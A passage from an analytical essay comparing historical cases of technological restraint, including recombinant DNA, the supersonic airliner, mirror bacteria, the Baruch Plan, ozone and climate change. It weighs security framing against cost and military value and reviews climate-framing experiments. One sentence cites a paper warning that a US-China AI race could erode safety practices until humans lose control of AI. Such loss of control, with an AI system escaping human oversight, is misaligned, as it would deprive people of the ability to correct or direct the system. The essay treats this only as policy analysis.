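| Low | Putting frog or insect DNA into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, weakened bacteria |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria |
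| High | Giving a virulent human germ resistance to more drugs | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists expected their first risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive". They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from very dangerous microbes and genes for toxins.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such categorical rules. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that an accident could lead to lawsuits and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day they accepted the statement, with four or five hands raised against it, including Watson's. Fear of outside regulation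 helped produce agreement, as it later did among American CFC makers. But the outsiders they feared were courts and legislators, and security officials played no part.

### Grant conditions and a city ordinance

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels for the weakened bacteria. At the second of those three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

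The guidelines were not law, but scientists who broke them could lose their NIH grants. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Accounts differ on how much choice companies had. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that federal agencies used their powers to make private laboratories comply. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) instead describes companies as complying voluntarily.

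Congress did not pass a binding law on recombinant DNA research, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research in the city. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by four months while a citizens' board studied the question. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines.

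In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council voted nine to none to make the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments and punished violations with fines of $200 a day and possible closure. If NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, scientists in Cambridge still needed the city's approval to use the weaker precautions. The rules did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day, a local news site, credits the 1976 debate for the city's biotechnology boom, though the presence of Harvard and MIT must also have helped.

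Specialists concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, since no experiment had caused harm. In hindsight the risk was probably small, so the restraint may not have prevented much harm. Still, it shows that scientists can agree to stop before anyone is hurt, and that a health agency and a city council can enforce limits without treating the issue as a matter of national security. This is further evidence against the universal claim.

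### Weapons off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the Asilomar meeting by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out of the discussion. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that a working group had proposed a paragraph urging governments to ban by treaty the alteration of microbes for any military purpose, but the organizers left it out of their draft. When someone asked why, Baltimore said the omission was deliberate because participants were divided, and some considered it a question of free inquiry. Berg then offered a vaguer sentence, that certain experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and it passed with few dissenters.

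Leaving weapons off the agenda probably made agreement easier, although nobody tried including them. The scientists barely met their noon deadline even without that topic. Soviet scientists also attended, and they could hardly have debated their own government's military research. The remaining questions were mostly technical, such as whether a bacterium was likely to escape and survive.

The omission made little difference in law, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, banned germ weapons however they were made. Its members confirmed in 1980 that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA. But even before Asilomar, the Soviet Union had started a secret programme, called FERMENT, to develop weapons with the technique. The Asilomar rules could reduce the danger from careless scientists, but they offered no protection against deliberate misuse. A statement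 from a scientific meeting would hardly have stopped a government that was willing to break a treaty. Cobb regrets that the meeting did not include Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued against germ weapons in 1969, because he would have understood the threat.

Recombinant DNA was useful for making weapons, and health arguments restrained it, but the Soviet weapons programme continued. The case therefore does not refute the military-value claim.

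### The vote against a supersonic airliner

Security arguments played a bigger part in the dispute over the supersonic airliner, where they favored building it. In 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to develop the Concorde, President Kennedy committed the United States to a faster aircraft. In his announcement at the Air Force Academy, he spoke of keeping the nation's lead in long-range aircraft. The commitment also reassured the Air Force, because his administration had recently cancelled a supersonic bomber. By 1971 the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the airliner, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the project.

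Noise was the best-established objection. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people hear as a bang in a strip tens of miles wide along its whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. Only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them, and almost 5,000 people filed claims for broken glass and plaster. Those booms averaged 1.3 pounds of pressure per square foot. By the end of the decade, Boeing's design had grown so heavy that engineers expected booms of 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. From 1967 William Shurcliff, a Boston-area scientist, campaigned against the booms in his spare time and mailed newspapers maps of the "bang zones".

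The cost was also a problem from the start. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had found "no economic justification" for the programme. In 1969 outside experts advised President Nixon to end it, but he continued it, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. His administration promised that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. That addressed the main complaint about sonic booms but weakened the business case, since the FAA had based many of its forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

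The ozone argument came late and rested on the least evidence. In 1969 a government panel said only that water vapour from the exhaust of supersonic aircraft might affect the upper atmosphere and the weather. The night before the House of Representatives voted in March 1971, Senator William Proxmire claimed that the aircraft would thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) records that the House voted 217 to 204 to delete the funding, one vote fewer than in the Crimson's headline. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes, according to the League's *SST* (1971).

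The money would have survived that House vote if seven members had switched sides, so Proxmire's warning may have mattered there. It explains less about the Senate's decision, because senators had already voted to cut off the money in December 1970. *The Supersonic Transport* attributes the defeat to a widespread impression that taxpayers were paying for a white elephant that would also be a public nuisance. Congress was therefore not acting on safety grounds alone, and it might well have kept funding an equally noisy aircraft that was sure to make money.

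Congress withdrew a subsidy but left Boeing free to continue developing its supersonic airliner at its own expense. Boeing never did, and HistoryLink, an online history site, reports that 7,500 Boeing workers lost their jobs immediately. The only actual ban came in 1972, when the FAA prohibited commercial jets from causing sonic booms over land. The armed forces had little to lose by then, because industry had already developed supersonic flight for military use.

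### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image versions of some parts, including short proteins and pieces of DNA, as *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* explains.

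Mirror organisms used to seem attractive because people thought they were safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined them as a self-contained system that would not affect other life. Manufacturers could have used them without worrying about infections, since ordinary viruses could not attack them.

In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in the journal *Science* that this isolation made mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. Organisms that normally feed on bacteria might not respond to it either. The bacterium could still grow, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. *Microbial Primer* says mirror bacteria would be extremely dangerous to people, animals and plants even without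 toxins, and calls them potential "accidental pathogens".

The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispelled these concerns, and they asked funders not to support attempts to create it. Their recommendation goes further than Asilomar, where scientists chose containment for most experiments and deferred only a few. No laboratory can contain microbes perfectly, and a single escape of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible. One of the organizers of the discussions that followed the recommendation estimated that creating mirror life could become possible in 10 to 30 years, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan.

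Officials have responded mostly with meetings and advice. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the risks, and the research service of the US Congress published a briefing. Germany's commission on biological safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the danger in a report the same year. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists these steps, along with workshops in Paris and Manchester. None of these steps prohibits laboratories from building a mirror bacterium. The restraint is voluntary and has no end date. So far synthetic biologists have given up a distant goal but can still make individual mirror molecules.

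The argument for leaving mirror life unmade is mainly about accidents, since even well-meaning scientists could let a bacterium escape. The weapons argument is about people who would release one on purpose. A government would have little reason to, since its own population would be just as vulnerable, but a group that wanted mass death might not care. Published methods could help such a group even if no responsible laboratory ever made the organism, so the risk of an attack affects what scientists should publish. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* therefore applies questions first developed for research on dangerous viruses. For example, scientists would have to explain whether an experiment addresses a problem that humanity must solve to protect itself from a significant threat.

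Mirror life falls partly in each column of the three markers. Its critics warn of a disaster for humanity and much of nature, which is close to presenting it as a threat to human survival. But they have taken the warning to journals, funders and safety committees, and they ask for measures within ordinary politics.

### Was little at stake?

A sceptic could say that people accepted these restraints because they had little to lose. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use. The airliner would probably have lost money. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so people give up nothing today by promising not to.

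Some of the people involved lost a lot. Mertz gave up her experiment in 1971. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned toad DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer, and Cohen and Boyer got the patents. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the pause, so the university evidently thought the technique might be valuable. Congress cancelled the airliner even though thousands of jobs were at stake and the president was telephoning undecided members to save it.

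Supporters of early action can also accept that the restraints required fairly little sacrifice, and answer that this is a reason to act early, before companies have factories and customers to protect. This is a good answer, but it means that these cases cannot show whether safety arguments would still lead to restraint once a technology had become valuable. The later history of recombinant DNA gives some reason to doubt that they would. As Yi notes, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the containment rules during the commercial race to clone the insulin gene. NIH relaxed the rules at about the same time, although by then there was also much better evidence that the work was safe.

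Mirror life will be a harder test if the estimate of 10 to 30 years is right, because scientists would have to keep their promise not to create it while research on useful mirror molecules steadily made it easier to do so.

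## Does the framing explain the results, or do cost and military value?

Biologists have lost almost nothing so far by giving up mirror bacteria, and several earlier restraints, such as those on CFCs and germ weapons, also required fairly small sacrifices. Governments may restrain whatever is easy to give up, with the way advocates describe the danger making little difference. Nathan Sears, the political scientist who proposed a security policy centred on humankind, went furthest in developing the opposing view, that governments will give up valuable things once they see a danger in the right way.

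### Ten threats to humanity

In a doctoral dissertation finished shortly before his death in 2023, Sears asked why states so seldom take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. By his count, governments succeeded fully or partly against four of the ten dangers he studied: ozone loss, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. They failed to put atomic energy under international control or to abolish nuclear weapons. They also failed to deal adequately with global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of species, and AI.

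Sears explained these results by how the great powers understood each danger. They could see it as a threat to all of humanity that required every country to accept limits, or they could worry mainly that a rival would get ahead. According to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the great powers can reach agreement when they focus on humanity, but they put their own power first when they focus on the nation. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence the advocates of each view had at home, and what leaders believed about the threat.

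If Sears is right, presenting AI as a matter of national security would make governments less likely to limit it early.

Sears counted ozone as a success for the survival-of-humanity framing, but Reagan's cabinet papers make it a counterexample to the claim that success needs a security framing. Both readings are possible because "extraordinary action" can refer to how much governments do or to the procedure they use. Governments agreed to phase out a whole class of profitable chemicals, which was extraordinary restraint, but they did it through ordinary treaties, statutes and licences. Some people also spoke of a danger to life on Earth, while the officials who settled American policy compared cancer deaths with costs. The procedure and the officials' reasons matter more to the question of whether governments need emergency politics to act, and both make ozone a counterexample.

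The other successes Sears cites give his explanation mixed support. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he warned the public about mankind's self-destruction, but his officials had argued mainly that the weapons were of little use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep nuclear weapons and all others were asked to do without. The superpowers had reason to support this even if they weren't worried about humanity's survival, because they did not want more countries to have the bomb.

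Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a fellow researcher, questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given the scale of Soviet cheating. Belfield also suggests that the control of anti-missile defences is missing from the list of successes. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit these defences because each feared that the other's would weaken its own deterrent and force it to build more missiles. This national security argument led both sides to restraint for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Rivals can evidently agree on a limit without thinking about humanity, if each expects the limit to make it safer.

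### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to control atomic energy fits Sears's explanation better. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's delegate, told a new UN commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

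The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. It also wanted to keep its veto. Baruch's plan left the Soviet Union exposed, because it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan exposed the Americans, who would have given up their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American approach, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

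Sears would say that fear of the rival outweighed fear of the bomb. But someone looking only at incentives would have predicted the same failure. The bomb was the most powerful weapon ever made, one country had a monopoly on it, and nobody could reliably detect a hidden bomb project without inspectors on site. The case is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall 2026) builds on Sears's work but gives incentives a larger role. In a summary for a general audience, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall explains that leading scientists and even many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy or a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. If so, the survival-of-humanity framing had never taken hold in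 Moscow, so national security did not displace it there.

Rendall sees this as an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they do, institutions and habits have formed around it. For the bomb, these included military commands, alliances and defence strategies. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear powers resist disarming partly because the weapons have become part of their identity.

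Rendall also suggests why nuclear weapons are still here although most people now fear them. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars rarer but would make the worst war far more destructive. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves eight years faces a total risk of about 8%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for avoiding other wars. Over a century the risk is about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the expected harm on to other countries and to people not yet born, and the next generation faces the same temptation.

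Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about. This is a problem for any theory that the right framing is enough, because people can accept that a danger threatens everyone and still not press their leaders to act.

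Rendall thinks the same logic may apply to AI, because each further advance could be very profitable but seem to add little risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could also weaken safety practices until humans lost control of the technology.

### Is Sears's explanation circular?

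Sears defined a failed attempt as one in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. A critic could object that this makes the theory circular, because the claim that failure is dangerous is then true by definition.

The objection is correct but limited, because defining success by a result does not make every explanation of that result circular. Doctors define recovery by a patient's condition and can still find out whether a drug causes it, provided they record who took the drug separately from who got better. Historians likewise need separate evidence of what leaders thought before they decided. If letters and minutes from early 1946 show that Truman feared Stalin more than the bomb, they can help explain what happened in December. It would be circular to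 infer from the absence of a treaty that national security prevailed.

Sears's emphasis on agreement among the great powers is harder to defend. A treaty between great powers is itself an agreement among them, so saying that agreement produced it explains little. His three underlying conditions are more useful, because observers can assess a balance of power or a leader's beliefs before the outcome is known. But two of the three, the balance of power and the influence of domestic groups, have as much to do with incentives as with framing.

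Researchers can also classify the same history differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, although Sears found at least partial success on both nuclear winter and non-proliferation. With only four successes in the original list, reclassifying one or two cases makes a large difference.

### From nuclear winter to climate change

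Nuclear winter may be the best example of leaders being influenced by framing an issue as a threat to humanity's survival. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would block so much sunlight that farming in the Northern Hemisphere would almost cease. The astronomer Carl Sagan soon warned of a real danger of human extinction. These warnings changed the military argument as well as the moral one, because a country that struck first and escaped retaliation might still starve.

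Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and most of the reductions came after the Cold War ended. By 1986 some scientists were predicting a much milder "nuclear autumn", but the superpowers still signed treaties after that to cut their arsenals, so those cuts probably did not depend on the most frightening forecast.

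The language of the nuclear winter debate stayed in use after the debate ended. *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) shows how scientists used Cold War imagery to bring climate change to governments' attention. An American panel had already made the basic forecast in 1979, estimating that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and that range stayed the same throughout the 1980s. Scientists did learn that methane and other gases accounted for about half of the warming, so the equivalent of a doubling might come as early as 2030, but the finding got little attention outside the field.

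Experts disagreed about how to respond to global warming. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1983 that human inventiveness would let most rich countries adapt, as people had always adapted to changes in the weather. An EPA report that year stressed how little anyone could foresee, warned that unexpected changes could be catastrophic, and dismissed a comparison of costs and benefits as "little more than guesswork". Framing can matter most in a dispute like this, where neither side can show what restraint would cost or save. In the ozone debate four years later, economists had an estimate that benefits would exceed costs by 100 to 1.

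In June 1988, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war". They presented no new hard evidence but called for a 20% cut in emissions by 2005. Allan credits this security language with moving climate change up the international agenda. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body that advises governments, and in 1992 governments agreed on a framework treaty.

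Allan is more convincing about where the language came from than about how much it achieved. The United States was in its hottest and driest summer since the 1930s, and the climate scientist James Hansen was telling Congress and reporters that warming had already begun. The ozone treaty, signed the previous September, had also given governments a model. Even on Allan's account, the warnings led to talks and new institutions but not to robust action or emergency measures. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by about a third by 2005. Fear of fallout had a similarly limited effect on nuclear testing.

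### Montreal and Kyoto

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an explanation that hardly needs framing. He compared the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases. Both agreements dealt with long-lived gases that affect the whole planet, and both had strong scientific support and an environmental framing. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* explains that people came to see climate science as the basis for international regulation like that already in place for CFCs. Yet the United States led the effort for the ozone treaty and never ratified Kyoto.

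Sunstein argued that the ozone treaty was an excellent bargain for the United States and Kyoto was a terrible one. On the EPA's figures, the ozone treaty would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, he used a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which estimated that the United States would pay about $325 billion and gain about $12 billion.

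Suppose that each of *N* countries must pay *c* to cut its own pollution, and that each country's cut is worth *b* to every country, including itself. If *b* > *c*, a country gains by acting even if no other country does. If *b* < *c* < *Nb*, all the countries gain if they all act, but each gains more by leaving the cuts to the others. By the EPA's estimates, the United States was in the first situation on ozone. Most countries have been in the second on climate, at least with the technology of the 1990s. Kyoto also set no limits for China or India, so Americans would have paid for cuts without getting many in return. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

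Total national costs and benefits do not explain everything. Shultz regarded controls on the United States alone as the worst outcome, although the EPA's figures implied that they would bring the country a huge gain. Companies would have had to pay at once for a gain that the whole population would have shared over more than a century.

Sunstein's figures for Kyoto also depend on disputed assumptions, such as how much weight to give to future generations and to unlikely disasters. A treaty that bound some rich countries for a few years was certain to have small benefits, so the figures are better evidence about Kyoto than about whether stopping climate change is worthwhile. Framing can also affect the assumptions that go into such calculations. The ozone treaty would have looked much less attractive if Reagan's officials had discounted future deaths.

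### When one restraint splits in two

Incentives include more than the total cost. Restraint is easier when good substitutes exist, when few producers have to agree, when cheating is visible, and when armed forces can manage without the technology. Makers of spray cans gave up CFCs in the 1970s because they had other propellants, years before anyone had replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could expect to sell the substitutes. By contrast, almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and some governments depend on revenue from selling them.

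The best way to separate the effects of cost and military value from those of framing is to find one episode in which people described two technologies similarly but treated them differently. The ozone negotiations were such an episode. The 1987 treaty ordered cuts in CFCs but only a freeze on halons, which armed forces needed. The main halons destroy three to ten times as much ozone per kilogram as common CFCs, so the danger cannot explain the weaker limit on halons.

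Nixon's 1969 review was similar. The public was angry about both chemical and biological weapons, but he gave up only biological weapons, the kind his officials thought they could do without. The moral arguments against the two were close but not identical, because germs can cause epidemics and gas cannot. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric nuclear tests but not underground ones. That split is less useful evidence, because concern about health and the difficulty of verification would have produced the same result.

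Landmines were about as useful to armies when governments banned them in 1997 as they had been a year earlier, before Canada moved the talks to a forum that focused on the victims and gave no government a veto. The forum and the framing therefore seem to have mattered a great deal for countries that could manage without mines, but they did not bring in the biggest military powers or keep the five members that later felt threatened by Russia from leaving.

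### Climate change under both framings

Governments have tried both framings on climate change for longer than on any other issue. They have negotiated about it as an environmental problem since the 1980s. In April 2007 Britain also took it to the UN Security Council, where ministers discussed droughts, migration and conflict. After further debates, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution in December 2021 to make climate risks a regular part of the council's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. Opponents argued that the subject belonged in the climate talks, where every country takes part.

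Neither framing has produced a climate agreement like the ozone treaty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left the agreement twice. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. E-IR's *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* describes the attempt to frame climate change as a security issue as between a partial success and an ultimate failure, and observes that in "high politics" states are concerned mainly with their own security and economic interests.

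This is evidence that security language is not enough, but weaker evidence about a full security response. The vetoed resolution was modest, and no major power has used emergency powers to cut its emissions deeply. *“Existentially” threatening?* (2025), a conference paper on nuclear and climate dangers, notes that action to match that description is "notably absent" in both cases. Perhaps calling a danger existential does little to prompt action, or perhaps few leaders who do so believe it.

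National security arguments have sometimes helped climate policy when both favored the same measures. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union sped up its move to renewable energy to reduce its dependence on Russian gas. It also bought liquefied gas elsewhere, and some members burned more coal for a time, because the aim was a secure supply rather than lower emissions.

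Falling costs have made a more visible difference. The price of solar panels dropped by about 90% during the 2010s, and countries then installed them much faster, including some whose governments cared little about climate treaties. But policy caused part of that drop. Germany subsidized solar power from the early 2000s, with strong support from environmentalists, and the demand encouraged manufacturers, especially in China, to build large factories. Similarly, chemical companies had more reason to develop substitutes for CFCs once they expected regulation. Cost and framing are therefore not fully separate explanations, because an argument that leads to a modest measure early can make a much stricter one affordable later.

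### Comparing the cases

A restraint tends to look less costly after it has worked, so the scores below rely as far as possible on what officials believed when they made the decision.

| Case | Main framing | Deciding forum | Cost of restraint | Military value | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy control, 1946 | Survival of humanity, mixed with national security | Heads of government, UN commission | Very high | Very high | Needed inspectors inside each country | None |
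| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Health and security | Heads of government, security officials | Moderate, as underground tests stayed legal | High, but underground tests met much of the need | Possible from outside | Lasting, but weapons development continued |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Noise, public expense, environment | Congress | Moderate, mainly jobs | Low | Hardly needed | Project ended |
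| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | National security in private, humanity in public | National Security Council | Low | Low, in American eyes | None | Wide membership, massive Soviet cheating |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Health | Scientists, health agency, city council | Low at first | Possible, but left off the agenda | Limited | Short pause, then rules that agencies relaxed |
| Ozone, 1987 | Health and environment | Domestic Policy Council, then the president | Low beside the benefits | Low, except for halons | Reports, backed by air measurements | Deep and lasting |
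| Climate change, since 1992 | Environment, later also security | Heads of government, legislatures | High | Indirect, through fuel and economic strength | Fairly good | Limited |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Humanitarian and security | Heads of government, legislatures | Moderate | Declining | International inspectors | Deep, with some serious breaches |
| Landmines, 1997 | Humanitarian | Foreign ministries, special conference | Low for most members | Moderate | Members' own reports | Deep among members, but major powers stayed out |

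Cost fits these results better than framing does. The two dangers that cost the most to restrain were framed differently, and governments did not deeply limit either one. Where the cost was low or moderate, governments accepted restraint on health, humanitarian and security grounds alike. Military value also fits the results, although it overlaps so much with cost that the two are hard to tell apart. Verification seems to matter less for reaching an agreement than for keeping it, since governments banned germ weapons without inspections and the Soviet Union then cheated.

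Nine cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than this. Even if framing, forum, cost, military value and verification were each divided into only two categories, there would be 32 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. No case combines very high military value with a purely health-based framing, so these cases cannot show whether a health argument could restrain a weapon that generals considered essential.

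The choice of cases is also uneven. Failed proposals can be harder to study than treaties because they may leave only a few letters, rather than an archive, a secretariat and anniversaries. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* attributes scholars' poor understanding of unsuccessful attempts partly to general neglect of them. Sears did better than most by including six failures. But his list contains only dangers that somebody had presented as threats to humanity, so it cannot show how often governments restrain dangers that nobody described that way.

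The hardest problem is that the framing tends to depend on the hazard, since nobody could have presented the atomic bomb mainly as a cause of skin cancer. Leaders who have already decided to give up something of little value may also announce the decision in terms of human survival, as Nixon did with germ weapons. To separate the effect of the framing from that of the hazard, researchers would have to describe one danger in different ways to similar groups of people, which they can do in surveys but not with historical cases.

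## Do security messages win more public support than health messages?

In a framing experiment, researchers write several messages about one problem, each stressing a different aspect of it. Participants read one message each, chosen at random, and then all answer the same questions. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions, so any difference in their answers comes from the messages or from chance. If people who read about national security rate their support for a policy at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and people who read about health rate it at 4.6, the estimated advantage of the security message is 0.4 points. Most experiments that include both security and health messages are about climate change, and their participants are mostly Americans.

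### Hope and anger about climate change

In December 2010, communication researchers gave 1,127 US residents one of three versions of an article on climate change. The versions were about 610 words long and had the same structure, but stressed the environment (376 readers), health (400) or national security (351). Each described the risks of climate change and the benefits of acting. The researchers sorted the readers into six groups by their existing views: the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. They then counted how often readers clicked on sentences to show that they felt hopeful or angry.

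The health article produced the most hope overall and the security article the least, although the effect of framing on hope was only marginally significant. The health article also produced the most hope among the Cautious, the Disengaged and the Dismissive. The Concerned found the most hope in the environmental article, and the Alarmed found slightly more in the security one. The security article produced the most anger and the health article the least. Among the Doubtful and the Dismissive, the two sentences that caused the most anger were both about security. One cited a Pentagon review that called global warming a "key issue", and the other called limits on warming a "win-win" for the climate and national security.

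The researchers warned that a security message might backfire with doubters but did not claim to know why. Doubters may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected. They may also have been angry at the experimenters for claims they found unbelievable. The Alarmed were also angriest after the security article, but the researchers thought anger would probably lead people who accept climate change to support action.

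The hope result is also hard to interpret. Of the people who read the health article, 57% marked a sentence as hopeful that said redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport would reduce road injuries and make residents fitter. They may have liked that remedy more than the health framing, and finding a sentence hopeful doesn't mean they would support a law.

### Security messages and support for policy

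Later experiments measured opinions. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) recruited 1,591 Americans online who were more liberal and better educated than the public. Each read one of ten short articles. Some argued that cutting emissions would help the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfil the Christian duty to care for creation. Half the articles also included 142 words denying that climate change was a serious problem. The table shows how far each article raised belief in the benefit it described, on a seven-point scale, compared with a brief neutral article.

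| Benefit the article described | Article alone | Article with denial |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Care for God's creation | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

McCright and colleagues found that neither the security article nor the health article detectably changed support for cutting emissions. Only the economic article did. The security article seems to have been much better than the health article at persuading readers of its own claim, but the researchers scored each article on a different question. People who read that cutting emissions would help national security were more likely to say so a few minutes later. Many readers probably already believed that cutting pollution was good for health, so the health article had less room to persuade them. The denial passage had more influence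 on support. The researchers estimate that it lowered support by about 0.6 points among extreme conservatives and 0.3 among moderates, and hardly changed the views of liberals.

One reason for the weak results may be that "national security" covers too many arguments. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, tested three separately: global instability, threats to particular places, and dependence on energy. The message about energy dependence had the strongest effect, but the effect was positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. Perhaps the message made some readers think of drilling for more oil at home. A message like this can appear to have no effect when researchers average all the answers, because the two parties' reactions cancel out.

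That result conflicts with the anger of the doubters in 2010, who leaned conservative, and with an online experiment that a student ran with 1,115 Americans around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the experiment, Democrats and independents who read a security article showed higher support for climate policy, but Republicans who read either a security or a health article supported it less than those who read neither. Republicans in the comparison group were as willing as everyone else to move military bases threatened by floods, but Republicans who had read that climate change was the reason were less willing.

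The speaker may matter as much as the argument. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people either a security or an environmental appeal about climate change, attributed to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, or no one. The security appeal mentioned migration and conflicts over land or water that could lead to war. When it came from military leaders, readers were more likely to see climate change as a security threat than when no speaker was named, but they were no more likely to support laws promoting renewable energy. When it came from Republican leaders, belief that climate change is a hoax fell by almost half a point. When it came from climate scientists, support for the laws fell. Some of these effects may be due to chance. The study compared eight versions with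 a named speaker on seven questions, and about three of those 56 comparisons would be expected to look statistically significant by chance alone.

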